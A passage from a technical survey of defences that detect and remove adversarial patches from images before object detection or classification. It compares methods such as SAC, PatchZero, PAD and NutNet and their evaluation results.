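The third test used the COCO segmenter, without retraining, in front of SSD, a one-pass detector. On clean images, mAP was 44.5% without SAC and 44.4% with it. Under 100 × 100 patches made with the DPatch method, SAC raised mAP from 16.9% to 39.1%. Under MIM, an attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps, SAC raised it from 10.4% to 38.5%. These results are good evidence that the segmenter doesn't depend on one detector, but weaker evidence about new kinds of patches, because DPatch and MIM also build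 a patch by following the detector's gradient with few limits on the patch's appearance.

### PatchZero's two training stages

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar front-end, developed at about the same time but trained on patches that attack the whole pipeline. Its patch detector also works pixel by pixel. The detector is a PSPNet, a segmentation network that combines information from regions of several sizes, and it starts from weights trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. It adds about 47 million parameters to the model it protects. PatchZero thresholds the detector's output at 0.5, enlarges the resulting mask by a few pixels to catch any it missed at the patch's border, and fills the area with the dataset's mean colour.

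Xu and colleagues trained the patch detector on equal numbers of attacked and clean images, in two stages:

1. In the first stage, the attacker optimises patches against the downstream model alone, meaning the object detector or classifier that PatchZero protects. The patch detector learns to find these patches.
2. Once the patch detector performs well on them, the attacker optimises new patches against both networks together. The training code generates these patches afresh at every step, using the patch detector's latest weights.

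The attacker in the second stage needs an approximate gradient for the threshold that turns probabilities into a mask. Xu and colleagues use the real threshold to compute the output, but replace it with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, to compute the gradient. This substitution is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Starting with the second stage would work badly because an untrained patch detector has nearly random gradients, and an attacker who followed them would produce misleading training examples. Generating new patches at every step matters because the patches' appearance changes as the patch detector improves. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious this training should converge, since the attacker can always respond to the latest weights, but they report that the patch detector became robust after some rounds.

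PatchZero's training therefore covers the joint attacks that SAC's self adversarial training leaves out, but it is less convenient. Every attack in both stages needs the downstream model and the correct labels for each image, and the second stage adapts the patch detector to that model. Xu and colleagues say the two-stage scheme greatly speeds up training, but they give no training times to compare with SAC's.

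### PatchZero on Pascal VOC

For object detection, Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero with a Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, using 120 × 120 patches at random locations. In the non-adaptive test, where the attacker did not account for PatchZero, the patches cut mAP@0.5 from 76.4% to 10.9%, and PatchZero raised it to 66.1%. On the stricter average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, mAP fell from 49.2% to 6.5% and rose to 41.5% with PatchZero. PatchZero's scores were lower under the adaptive attack.

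PatchZero also tested removal with the true mask, to show how well a perfect segmenter would do, and reached 68.8% mAP@0.5. PatchZero's result with its own masks was 10.3 points below the clean score, and 7.6 of those points would remain even with perfect masks, because the patch or the fill covers part of the scene. Better segmentation could therefore recover at most 2.7 points. On images without a patch, PatchZero lowered mAP@0.5 by 1.1 points, to 75.3%.

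These results aren't directly comparable with SAC's. In the VOC experiments, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly let the attacker choose any colour. The datasets and patch sizes also differ. Xu and colleagues say they couldn't compare the two defences directly because SAC's code wasn't available.

PatchZero also worked on patch shapes absent from its training data. Xu and colleagues trained a version on square patches and tested it on Dynamic APRICOT, which has diamonds, octagons and rectangles. The attack reduced the undefended detector's mAP from 27.33% to zero, but with PatchZero, mAP under attack was 20.67%. In one of their failure cases, the patch detector missed a patch whose texture resembled the background.

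### APRICOT's photographs of printed patches

All of these tests pasted patches into image files. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) instead studies printed patches, which 20 volunteers photographed in public places with their phones. The 60 patches are appearing attacks, with one circular and one square patch for each pairing of ten COCO classes, such as apple or suitcase, with three detectors. The 1,011 photographs vary in distance, lighting and viewing angle, and about a quarter show a patch on bent card.

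Printed patches were much weaker than digital ones. Braunegg and colleagues counted an attack as a targeted success if the detector reported the intended class at the patch with a confidence above 0.3. Patches made for Faster R-CNN succeeded against it in 50% of digital tests but only 17% of photographs. Size probably accounts for part of the drop, since the patches covered 5% to 25% of the digital images and typically about 2% of the photographs. Across patches made for all three detectors, the targeted success rate against Faster R-CNN was 11% in photographs.

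The printed patches were also easy to find. Braunegg and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN to draw boxes around patches, using COCO images with synthetic patches pasted in. It detected the printed patches with an AP@0.5 of 94.3%. A control version, trained on squares and other shapes filled with random noise, reached 93.6%. The noise had no adversarial content, so the network must have relied on superficial features such as colour, texture and outline. A defence that finds APRICOT's patches may therefore have learned only to detect bright, busy shapes.

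Both of those networks had also learned to detect COCO's ordinary objects. When Braunegg and colleagues trained on patches alone, AP fell to 73.9% with adversarial patches and 47.8% with noise. Wu and colleagues found the opposite with NAPGuard's dataset, where a network with only a patch class did better. Braunegg and colleagues think learning about normal objects reduces false alarms. That may help more when the test patches are similar to the training ones, as in APRICOT, than when the difficulty is recognising unfamiliar patches.

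### APRICOT-Mask and the printed-patch test

APRICOT marks each patch with a box, which isn't enough to train a segmenter. Liu and colleagues had three annotators outline the patches by hand and released the results as APRICOT-Mask, with a pixel mask and a tighter box for every patch.

Liu and colleagues used APRICOT to test SAC on printed patches. APRICOT has no training set, only a development set of 138 photographs and a test set of 873, so they trained on the test set and evaluated on the development set. The two sets contain different patches, and different people took the photographs. They trained a new segmenter, a larger U-Net with 64 filters in its first layer, for 100 epochs on random crops, 60% of which contained a patch. They don't mention using self adversarial training for this version.

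Targeted attacks succeeded on 11 of 138 photographs (7.97%) without a defence and on 3 (2.17%) with SAC. With so few successes, the true rate under SAC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%. The photographs show only six different patches, which adds to the uncertainty.

The test was also fairly easy for the defence. The attack failed against the undefended detector in 127 of the 138 photographs, partly because the patches were made to target other models. The patches also predate SAC, so none was designed to evade a segmenter. And because APRICOT has no labels for the ordinary objects in its photographs, the test can't show whether SAC erased any of those objects. The result is encouraging evidence that SAC works against printed appearing attacks, but it is much weaker than the evidence from the digital experiments.

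### Patches that look different from the training data

A segmenter that can handle patches with a new outline may still miss patches with a new pattern. In *False Positives Matter* (2026), Jing, Wang and colleagues tested SAC against 11 patches on photographs of pedestrians. With Faster R-CNN as the detector, SAC raised mAP from 57.9% to 81.8% on a patch that attacks the objectness score. On six other patches, labeled P1 to P6, the change in mAP ranged from −0.1 to +4.8 points, and it was less than one point on four of them. SAC helped just as little on those four patches with DETR, and raised mAP by at most two points with YOLOv8.

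SAC probably left most of those patches unmarked, since erasing them should have changed the score. The score on clean images also stayed the same for all three detectors. Jing and colleagues warn that a front-end may make mistakes without changing the clean score, such as erasing a face or a shop window in a way that doesn't affect pedestrian detection.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) retrained the segmenters of SAC and PatchZero on patched vehicles in a driving simulator. Both removed noisy patches cleanly but missed a mosaic pattern that resembled the surroundings. The comparison relies on example images and gives no error rates for the masks, but it is consistent with PatchZero's own failure on a patch that matched its background.

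Segmenters seem to generalise better from subtle patches to obvious ones than the reverse. Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero on one type of attack at a time and tested it on others, using an ImageNet classifier. The most useful training attack was Carlini-Wagner, which produced subtler patches and did the least damage to the undefended classifier. After training on it, PatchZero kept accuracy at about 80.7% under both of the other attacks, within half a point of versions trained on those attacks. Versions trained on the other two attacks, whose patches are more conspicuous, reached 67.0% and 71.7% under Carlini-Wagner, compared with 77.4% for the version trained on it.

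*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) identifies the shortage of patch datasets as a significant limit on new defences. Zheng and colleagues report that their more diverse collection can improve the AP@0.5 of existing defences by 15.09%.

Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (2026), object that retraining requires too many resources to keep up with new attacks. SAC's two rounds of training on COCO take a modest amount of computation, about 83 GPU-hours in total, not counting the time to generate the 55,000 attacked images. It is harder to obtain patches that resemble future attacks, and more computation doesn't guarantee that they will.

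Some recent defences avoid this training by using a general-purpose segmenter. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) can outline almost any region of an image without having learned about patches. Wang and colleagues compute heatmaps of unusual texture and edges, then keep the SAM regions that overlap them enough. Jing and colleagues use a multimodal language model to suggest boxes and points for a patch's location, and a later version of SAM turns these into a mask. In both designs SAM supplies an accurate outline, but another component has to identify which regions are suspicious.

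## Completing the mask and filling the removed area

A segmenter's mask may have gaps, especially when an attacker has tuned the patch to fool the segmenter. SAC fills these gaps by shape completion, which relies on an assumption about the patch's shape. Every front-end must also fill the marked area with something, such as black pixels or generated background.

### How shape completion works

Liu and colleagues assume that the patch is a square with sides of $s$ pixels. Let $B$ be the segmenter's binary mask. The Hamming distance $d_H$ between two masks is the number of pixels where they differ. SAC compares $B$ with every possible $s \times s$ square in the image and keeps each square $Q$ for which

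$$\frac{d_H(B, Q)}{s^2} \le \gamma.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The completed mask is the union of all the squares that pass.

If the segmenter's mask is within $\gamma$ of the true patch mask $M$, the completed mask covers the whole patch. The proof takes two lines:

1. $M$ is itself an $s \times s$ square, so it is one of the squares that SAC compares with $B$.
2. By assumption $d_H(B, M)/s^2 \le \gamma$, so SAC keeps $M$, and the union contains every pixel of it.

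No smaller mask gives the same guarantee. Any square that passes the test could be the real patch, so a mask that omits even one of its pixels could leave part of the patch in the image.

Suppose $s = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, which allows 3,000 wrong pixels. If the segmenter misses 2,000 patch pixels and marks 500 clean ones, the distance is 2,500/10,000 = 0.25. This is below $\gamma$, so shape completion covers the patch.

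Even if the segmenter's output is perfect, the completed mask covers some clean image around the patch, because squares slightly to one side of the patch also pass. A square shifted sideways by $k$ pixels misses a strip of $100k$ patch pixels and adds an equal strip of clean ones, so its distance is $0.02k$. This is within 0.3 for shifts of up to 15 pixels, so the mask grows by up to 15 pixels on each side. The distance increases faster for diagonal shifts, which cuts off the mask's corners. The final mask has 16,420 pixels, 64% more than the patch.

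Comparing every square with the mask pixel by pixel would be slow. A 500 × 500 image has 160,801 positions for a 100 × 100 square, and checking all 250,000 pixels each time would take about 40 billion comparisons. Liu and colleagues use running sums instead. For each pixel, they store the number of marked pixels in the rectangle between it and the top-left corner of the image. Four of these sums give the count inside any square: take the sum at its bottom-right corner, subtract the sums for the areas above it and to its left, and add back the area subtracted twice. The distance follows directly:

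$$d_H(B, Q) = s^2 + |B| - 2\,|B \cap Q|,$$

where $|B|$ is the number of marked pixels in the whole image and $|B \cap Q|$ is the number inside the square. A second set of running sums, this time over the corners of the squares that passed, shows which pixels at least one of them covers. For each patch size and tolerance, the work grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

### The search over tolerances

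A real defender doesn't know the patch's size, so SAC tries several and combines the results. Liu and colleagues used sides of 25, 50, 75 and 100 pixels on xView, and added 125 on COCO.

The tolerance is harder to choose. If it is too low, no square passes. If it is too high, SAC blanks a large area around the patch. At $\gamma = 1$ it would blank every image completely, even with no marked pixels, because an empty mask differs from any square in exactly $s^2$ pixels. SAC therefore starts low and raises the tolerance in up to 15 steps:

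$$\gamma_t = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,t-1}.$$

The values are 0.1, 0.37, 0.56, 0.69 and so on, up to 0.994. The search stops as soon as a square of any size passes. If none does, SAC treats the image as having no patch and blanks nothing.

This stopping rule weakens the guarantee, which holds only for the tolerance at which the search stops. The two examples below are derived from the published algorithm, not from experiments.

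Suppose the segmenter marks a clean 25 × 25 square inside a 100 × 100 patch and misses the rest. That square matches the smallest size perfectly, so the search stops at $\gamma = 0.1$. The completed mask has 725 pixels, and 93% of the patch stays in the image. The square over the whole patch would have passed only at the ninth step, where $\gamma$ is about 0.95. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the segmenter's mask was at a distance of 0.94 from the true one. But a mask that far from the true one can still pass at a low $\gamma$, as if it were a close match.

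The search can also stop too early when the segmenter is fairly accurate. If the segmenter marks a clean 100 × 100 square in the middle of a 125 × 125 patch, the square's distance from the true mask is 0.36, so the second tolerance, 0.37, would be enough to cover the patch. The search stops at 0.1 instead, leaving 23% of the patch uncovered.

Liu and colleagues' tuning results suggest that early stopping was not a common problem in their tests. On 200 xView images under adaptive attack, starting the search at 0.4 instead of 0.1, with the other settings unchanged, gave almost the same mAP against 100 × 100 patches (17.4% compared with 17.5%). A higher start makes the first mask larger, so it should have helped if the search often stopped too soon. A patch designed to leave one small, clean square marked would be a harder test.

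Stopping the search at a low maximum did more harm. With a slower schedule and only five steps, $\gamma$ reached 0.41, and mAP was 12.5%. SAC evidently needs high tolerances for masks that the attacker has badly damaged.

### Several patches, large patches and false alarms

The distance formula has another consequence. A square passes only if

$$2\,|B \cap Q| - |B| \ge (1 - \gamma)\,s^2.$$

Since $\gamma$ is always below 1, the right-hand side is positive, so the square must contain more than half of the marked pixels in the image.

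Suppose an image has two 100 × 100 patches, far apart, and the segmenter marks both perfectly. No square contains more than half of the marked pixels, so none passes at any tolerance. SAC returns an empty mask and leaves both patches in place. If the segmenter marks slightly more of one patch, SAC may cover that one but not the other. A single 200 × 200 patch causes the same failure, because the largest square SAC considers covers at most 39% of it.

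Liu and colleagues assume one patch per image, with a size from their list, so their guarantee doesn't cover these large or multiple patches. The segmenter had found the patches, but shape completion discarded that information. Erasing every pixel that either step marked, as Liu and colleagues do for patches that aren't square, would also help in these cases.

This weakness could contribute to SAC's poor results in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, who put a patch on every labelled person in an image. The segmenter is probably the larger problem, because retraining SAC on their dataset raised its person AP on the cloak patch from 4.17% to 71.29%.

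Shape completion can also enlarge false alarms. At the final tolerance of 0.994, a 2 × 2 block of wrongly marked pixels is enough for every 25 × 25 square that contains it to pass, and together these squares black out a 48 × 48 area. SAC didn't lower mAP on clean images from COCO or xView, so such errors were either rare there or mostly harmless. They could be more common on images unlike those the segmenter was trained on.

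PatchZero enlarges the mask by a few pixels, which requires no assumption about the size, shape or number of patches. On RESISC-45, a set of aerial photographs, Xu and colleagues found that their patch detector marked 99.8% of patch pixels under a non-adaptive attack and 98.8% under an adaptive one. They noted that the remaining 1%, especially at the patch's border, could still affect accuracy. Enlarging the mask slightly suits narrow gaps like these, but it wouldn't be enough if the segmenter missed a fifth of the patch.

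### What to put in the hole

The simplest filling is a constant colour. SAC uses black. NutNet, a defence that looks for regions it can't reconstruct well, uses a mid-grey with all three colour values at 128. PatchZero uses the dataset's mean colour $\bar X$:

$$\hat x = x \odot (1 - M) + \bar X \odot M.$$

PatchZero fills the masked pixels with the mean colour. Networks often subtract this colour from an image before processing it, which turns the filled pixels into zeros and gives the method its name. The filled area still has a visible edge where it meets the scene.

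Other defences try to continue the surrounding picture into the hole. Jedi, which looks for regions with unusually high entropy, works inwards from the edge and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of nearby pixels outside the mask. This takes little computation and produces a smooth area without much detail. DIFFender uses generative inpainting, which fills the hole with newly generated content. It does this with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, using prompts tuned for restoration.

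The case for inpainting is that a black hole destroys context that the detector could use. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, make this argument and propose a network called RLID that locates the patch and fills it. The filling part adjusts the features $f$ in the patch region to match those in a ring around it:

$$f' = \frac{f - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}\,\sigma_n + \mu_n,$$

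where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation in a slightly enlarged patch region, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are those in the ring. Chen and Wei use a ring because the rest of the image is mostly background. If a patch covers part of a road sign, the nearby pixels are a better guide to what the patch hides than distant trees are.

RLID's training also penalises differences between the features that another network, VGG19, extracts from the repaired and original images. Deeper layers get more weight because a patch's effect grows as it passes through a network. Chen and Wei trained the locating and inpainting parts in alternating stages rather than together, because locating a patch pushed the shared features towards a yes-or-no answer for each region, while inpainting needed detailed information about the scene.

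On traffic-sign classification with patches covering 5% of the image, RLID averaged 87.14% accuracy, compared with 64.50% for local gradient smoothing, an older defence that smooths areas with sharp changes. The two defences also locate patches differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much the filling helped. Traffic signs also suit inpainting because they come in a few dozen standard designs that a network can learn.

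Zheng and colleagues compared fillings more directly by combining nine defences with black, grey and inpainted fillings and measuring person AP. Black did better than grey, while results for inpainting varied by defence. The choice of filling mattered much less than how well the defence found the patch. They conclude that slow, precise restoration is unnecessary because the filling only has to stop the patch from working.

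This is the best evidence on the question, but it covers only the detection of people. Liu and colleagues found that SAC's black squares sometimes caused false detections on COCO, where they resemble televisions, traffic lights and suitcases. Person AP doesn't count a falsely detected television as an error, so it wouldn't reflect this disadvantage of black. Zheng and colleagues also didn't test PatchZero's mean-colour fill, although the average colour of many photographs is usually close to mid-grey.

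The choice of filling matters more in semantic segmentation than in object detection, because a segmentation model must assign a class to every pixel, while a detector can ignore a blank square. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) shows that a segmentation model treats a solid-colour filling as a separate object, and uses inpainting to avoid this.

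### What a filling can't restore

Inpainting can only estimate what is behind an opaque patch from the surroundings. If the patch covers part of a car, inpainting may extend the car into the hole and make it easier to detect. If the patch covers the whole car, the surroundings are road, and the inpainting network will most likely fill the hole with more road.

Xu and colleagues used perfect masks to measure how much accuracy is lost to covered content and to the filling itself. The loss depends heavily on the patch's size. On ImageNet classification, with patches covering 2% of the image, accuracy was 81.42% with a perfect mask, compared with 81.60% on clean images. On RESISC-45, with patches covering 9%, it was 87.8%, compared with 92.9%. Better inpainting could therefore add at most about 0.2 points on ImageNet and about five on RESISC-45.

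For object detection on Pascal VOC, the loss was greater when the benchmark required more accurate boxes. With perfect masks, AP was a tenth below its clean value at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and about a sixth below at 0.75 (44.4% against 52.6%). A plausible reason is that a detector can often recognise a partly covered object but can't locate its hidden edge precisely.

Another option is to leave the hole blank and train the detector to handle it. Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with black squares in random places, so that it learns not to classify them as televisions and gets better at recognising partly covered objects, but they don't report results for this. It should take much less computation than adversarial training, because drawing a black square takes no optimisation. However, it requires retraining the detector, which a removal front-end otherwise avoids.

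### Segment and Recover

The case for inpainting should be strongest when the patch covers a large part of an object. Gu and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Segment and Recover*, designed a front-end called SAR for this situation. It needs no training on patches and has four steps:

1. SAR recompresses the image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, and measures how much each area changes. Patches tend to have a lot of fine detail, so they change more than their surroundings.
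2. It also measures how much information each small window shares with its neighbours, and averages the two results into one heatmap.
3. FastSAM, a faster relative of the Segment Anything Model, divides the image into regions. SAR marks the regions that overlap strongly with the heatmap.
4. An inpainting network fills the marked regions.

The inpainting network has to fill wide holes. An ordinary convolution uses a small neighbourhood of pixels, which in the middle of a wide hole are all missing. SAR's network therefore has a second branch that applies a Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves that each extend across the whole picture. Changing one wave affects every pixel, so this branch can bring information from the edge of the hole, or beyond it, into the centre.

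Gu and Jafarnejadsani compared inpainting with black filling on drone photographs in which patches covered 10% to 40% of an object's box. They report that the detectors could identify objects after inpainting, whereas black filling could hide so much that detection failed. This may be compatible with Zheng and colleagues' results, since the benefit of inpainting may depend on how much of the object is missing. However, inpainting took 54 to 57 milliseconds per image, nearly all of SAR's reported processing time, and roughly halved the speed of the system.

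SAR's other results call for caution. In the main comparison, two defences have identical scores in six consecutive columns for the same detector. The undefended YOLOv11 scored 0.57 on clean images but 0.69 with patches covering 30% of each object. With SAR in front of Faster R-CNN, the score rose from 0.65 on clean images to 0.88 with patches covering 40%. Larger patches should make detection harder, so these increases are hard to explain.

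Gu and Jafarnejadsani misleadingly call this score "certified recall". That term means the share of objects that a defence provably protects against every attack in a stated threat model, and SAR has no such proof. The patches they describe as adaptive changed in size and position as a simulated drone followed a car, but the attack targeted the detector, not SAR.

SAR also fails against the Translucent Patch, an attack that puts small coloured dots on the camera lens. The dots only tint the image, so the original content remains partly visible, but SAR has to locate the affected area before it can restore it.

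## Locating patches without training on attack examples

A patch segmenter works best on patches that resemble its training data. Several defences avoid this dependence by looking for a property that their designers expect patches to have and ordinary scenes to lack, such as densely packed edges. The front-end measures this property across the image and marks the areas where it is strongest. This doesn't require collecting attacked images, but the front-end misses patches that lack the property and erases ordinary content that has it.

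### Dense edges

An early example is Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), a defence for image classifiers. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, observed that the patches of the time packed many abrupt changes in pixel value into a small area. LGS measures these changes with the image gradient, which compares each pixel with its horizontal and vertical neighbours. (This is not the gradient of the loss that an attacker follows.) Its magnitude at a pixel is

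$$\lVert \nabla x \rVert = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two directions. LGS then takes three steps:

1. It rescales the magnitudes so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Call the result $g$.
2. It divides $g$ into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, and sets a block to zero unless its average exceeds 0.1.
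3. It multiplies each pixel by $1 - \lambda g$, capping $\lambda g$ at 1. The strongest setting in the tests was $\lambda = 2.3$.

With this setting, a pixel where $g = 0.2$ keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel where $g$ exceeds about 0.43 turns black. Flat areas inside the patch don't change. LGS therefore darkens a patch's edges without covering the whole patch, and it has no binary mask.

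On ImageNet classification, patches covering about 2% of the image cut the accuracy of the Inception-v3 network from 75.61% to 11.00%, and local gradients smoothing (LGS) raised it to 70.90%. Naseer and colleagues placed these patches near the image border, where smoothing rarely damages the main object. A patch on a person's chest is a harder case because smoothing there can also damage the detector's view of the person.

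The original LGS experiments didn't include an object detector, but Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, ran LGS in front of Faster R-CNN on Inria's pedestrian photographs. LGS raised mAP from 52.5% to 96.0% against a DPatch in the corner, but only from 60.7% to 61.3% against a naturalistic patch. In their example image, LGS removed outlines in the scene but left the naturalistic patch in place.

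Foliage, railings and printed text also have dense edges. Even without an attack, LGS lowered Inception-v3's accuracy to 71.05%, so it evidently alters some detail that the classifier uses. Because $g$ is scaled relative to the sharpest edge in the picture, a patch with moderate contrast gets a lower score next to a black-and-white sign than in a hazy street. A smooth patch may never reach the threshold.

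### Varied pixel values

Jedi, which Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues published in 2023, looks for areas where pixel values are unusually varied. It measures this with entropy. If $p_v$ is the share of pixels in a small window that have grey level $v$, the window's entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

- Two equally frequent grey levels give $-2 \times \tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit.
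- With 256 equally frequent levels, the result is $-256 \times \tfrac{1}{256} \log_2 \tfrac{1}{256} = 8$ bits.

A plain wall has near-zero entropy, while a colourful, noisy patch has high entropy. The maximum entropy depends on the window size. An 8 × 8 window has only 64 pixels, so its entropy can't exceed 6 bits.

In the pseudocode given in *SpaNN*, Jedi builds its mask from an entropy map of the image. It sets every value below a threshold to zero, and the threshold depends on the entropy of clean images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, takes the resulting map rather than the image and turns the remaining fragments into a more complete region. A second threshold then gives the mask.

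Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detected 90% of patches and recovered up to 94% of successfully attacked images. Later tests with object detectors gave less consistent results.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* that complex backgrounds also have high entropy, and that shrinking or blurring a patch lowers its entropy. In their tests, Jedi barely changed YOLOv2's person AP on clean Inria images, but it cut mAP on clean COCO images from 38.0% to 21.1%. COCO's scenes are more varied, so Jedi probably erased more ordinary texture from them.

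A high detection score doesn't prove that Jedi found the patch. Jing and colleagues found that its mask covered at least half of a 75 × 75 DPatch patch only 9.38% of the time, yet Jedi raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 52.5% to 94.2%. Partial coverage may have been enough. Jedi can also weaken a patch without locating it. On APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, the masks missed the patches, so Jing and colleagues attribute Jedi's benefit to the resizing in its autoencoder step.

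### Unusually strong activations

Z-mask, by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2023), measures the response inside the network that it protects. A convolutional network turns an image into a series of feature maps. The values in these maps, called activations, record how strongly each area matches a pattern that the network has learned. A small patch that changes the output for a whole scene may need to produce unusually strong activations. A z-score expresses how unusual an activation $a$ is:

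$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 0.5, an activation of 4 has a z-score of 4, well outside the normal range. Feature maps keep the layout of the image, so an area of high z-scores points to an area of pixels to mask. The match is coarse in deep layers, such as YOLOv2's final grid.

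This approach needs no attacked images, but it needs clean-image statistics for each network. Ordinary objects can cause false alarms, because a network also responds strongly to things it recognises clearly. The approach can also miss hiding patches, because they are designed to lower the detector's scores. Lin and colleagues note a similar difficulty with a detector's saliency maps, where hiding patches and ordinary background look much alike.

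The assumption may also depend on the type of network. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFender*, tested a different defence that limits unusually large internal features. With this defence, Inception-v3, a convolutional network, had 61.3% accuracy under attack, but Swin-S, a transformer, had only 6.3%. They attribute the gap to the defence's design, which suits convolutional feature maps. Z-scores taken from such maps could have the same limitation.

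### Mismatch with the surroundings

Jing and colleagues base their defence, PAD, on the assumption that two properties set a patch apart from the scene around it. Semantic independence means that the surroundings carry no information about the patch's content. Spatial heterogeneity means that the patch differs in image quality from the rest of the picture, because it comes from a different source.

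PAD measures semantic independence with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one region reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B).$$

Here $H(A \mid B)$ is the entropy that remains in $A$ once $B$ is known. PAD slides a window across the image, calculates its mutual information with the windows above, below, left and right, and stores the average in a heatmap.

The published formulas don't quite match the reasoning behind them. Independence should make mutual information low, but PAD keeps the areas where the heatmap is high. This may still work because of how the measure behaves in small windows. Suppose PAD pairs each pixel in one 16 × 16 window with the pixel at the same position in the next, and all 256 pixels in each window have different values. Each value in the first window then occurs with exactly one value in the second, so the formula gives 8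 bits, the highest possible score, even if both windows contain unrelated noise. Two plain windows give zero. A patch may therefore score highly mainly because its pixel values vary a lot, which would make the measure closer to Jedi's entropy than Jing and colleagues suggest. They argue that PAD handles complex backgrounds better because neighbouring parts of a background remain related.

For spatial heterogeneity, PAD recompresses the image as a JPEG. JPEG compression describes each small block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Lower quality means coarser rounding. If an area has already gone through compression at a certain quality, compressing it again at about that quality changes it little. PAD tries several quality settings $Q$ and measures the change at each pixel:

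$$D(x, y, Q) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big[f(x,y,i) - f_Q(x,y,i)\big]^2,$$

where $f$ is the original image, $f_Q$ the recompressed one and $c$ the number of colour channels. At a setting close to the photograph's own quality, the scene changes least and a patch of different quality stands out. A logo or caption that somebody has added to a photograph would stand out for the same reason.

To get a mask, PAD rescales the two heatmaps to the same range and averages them. It then sets the lowest 80% of values to zero, deletes isolated specks and fills small gaps. The Segment Anything Model outlines every region in the image, and PAD marks a region as a patch if more than half of it lies in the area that remains. This works only if the model outlines the patch separately, because a region that combines a small patch with a large coat would lie mostly outside that area.

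Under the 80% rule, a fifth of every heatmap passes the threshold, even when the image has no patch. Jing and colleagues say that in clean images these areas are usually scattered, so the clean-up step removes them. The rule also limits the size of patch that PAD can find. If a patch covers 40% of the image or more, a fifth of the heatmap can cover at most half of the patch, unless gap-filling adds enough area. The published settings imply this limit, although Jing and colleagues say that PAD doesn't limit the proportion of the image that patches cover.

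PAD was tested on Inria with 11 patches, using the same settings throughout. With Faster R-CNN, it raised mAP from 50.4% to 84.6% against the patch by Thys and colleagues that lowers objectness. Against six naturalistic patches, mAP ranged from 47.7% to 74.3% without a defence and from 68.4% to 89.2% with PAD. PAD covered at least half of every DPatch patch, but did so for only 31% to 81% of the naturalistic patches, depending on the design. Some of the patches it missed were tiny ones on distant pedestrians.

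Recompression did most of the work in these digital tests. The table shows mAP (%) for YOLOv8 with each heatmap alone and with both:

| Patch | Mutual information only | Recompression only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, objectness | 78.6 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Thys and colleagues, "Upper" | 86.7 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Naturalistic, P3 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 78.7 |
| Naturalistic, P4 | 77.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
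| Naturalistic, P5 | 74.0 | 82.2 | 81.5 |

Adding mutual information to recompression gained at most 2.6 points and lost almost a point on two patches. Recompression detects a pasted patch easily because the patch comes from another file. A camera, however, captures a printed patch together with the scene and compresses both in the same way. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that recompression is weaker for printed patches and say that mutual information then works better, but they give no separate scores for them. On APRICOT's development photographs, where few attacks succeed even without a defence, PAD left the attack success rate at 2.27%, close to SAC's 2.17%, although only SAC had trained on APRICOT patches.

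### Areas that an autoencoder can't rebuild

NutNet, by Lin and colleagues, uses an autoencoder trained to reconstruct clean images. It treats whatever the autoencoder reconstructs badly as a patch, so it doesn't need a description of what a patch looks like.

An autoencoder that has seen only clean images is not enough. Lin and colleagues found that it learns a shortcut, copying its input to its output, and this works just as well for patches. They want an autoencoder $E$ that rebuilds a clean image $x$ well and any other image $x'$ badly:

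$$\min_E\ \text{Dist}\big(x, E(x)\big) - \text{Dist}\big(x', E(x')\big),$$

where Dist is the difference between the input and the rebuilt version. To get examples of $x'$ without running attacks, they paste blocks of random noise onto clean images, stretching and scaling the noise to vary its pattern. The autoencoder must still rebuild the clean images, but for the altered ones its output should be plain noise. They call this destructive training, because it destroys the network's general ability to copy. Gaussian and uniform noise worked about equally well.

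NutNet also divides the image into small blocks and processes each one separately. A 416 × 416 image yields 1,024 blocks of 13 × 13 pixels. A patch that covers a small part of the image can fill several blocks completely, which makes it easier to distinguish from clean content. Small blocks also allow a small network, with about 5,000 parameters compared with over a million in SAC's segmenter.

NutNet combines two masks. The first marks every block whose average error exceeds a threshold $\kappa_1$, and the second marks every pixel whose own error exceeds $\kappa_2$. Only pixels in both masks count as part of a patch. The block mask alone would erase clean pixels around the patch's edge. The pixel mask alone would do more damage, because the autoencoder often rebuilds fine natural detail badly too. Those errors rarely fill a whole block, so requiring both masks protects that detail. YOLOv3's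 mAP on clean COCO images fell from 51.3% to 31.4% with only the pixel mask, but only to 49.5% with both.

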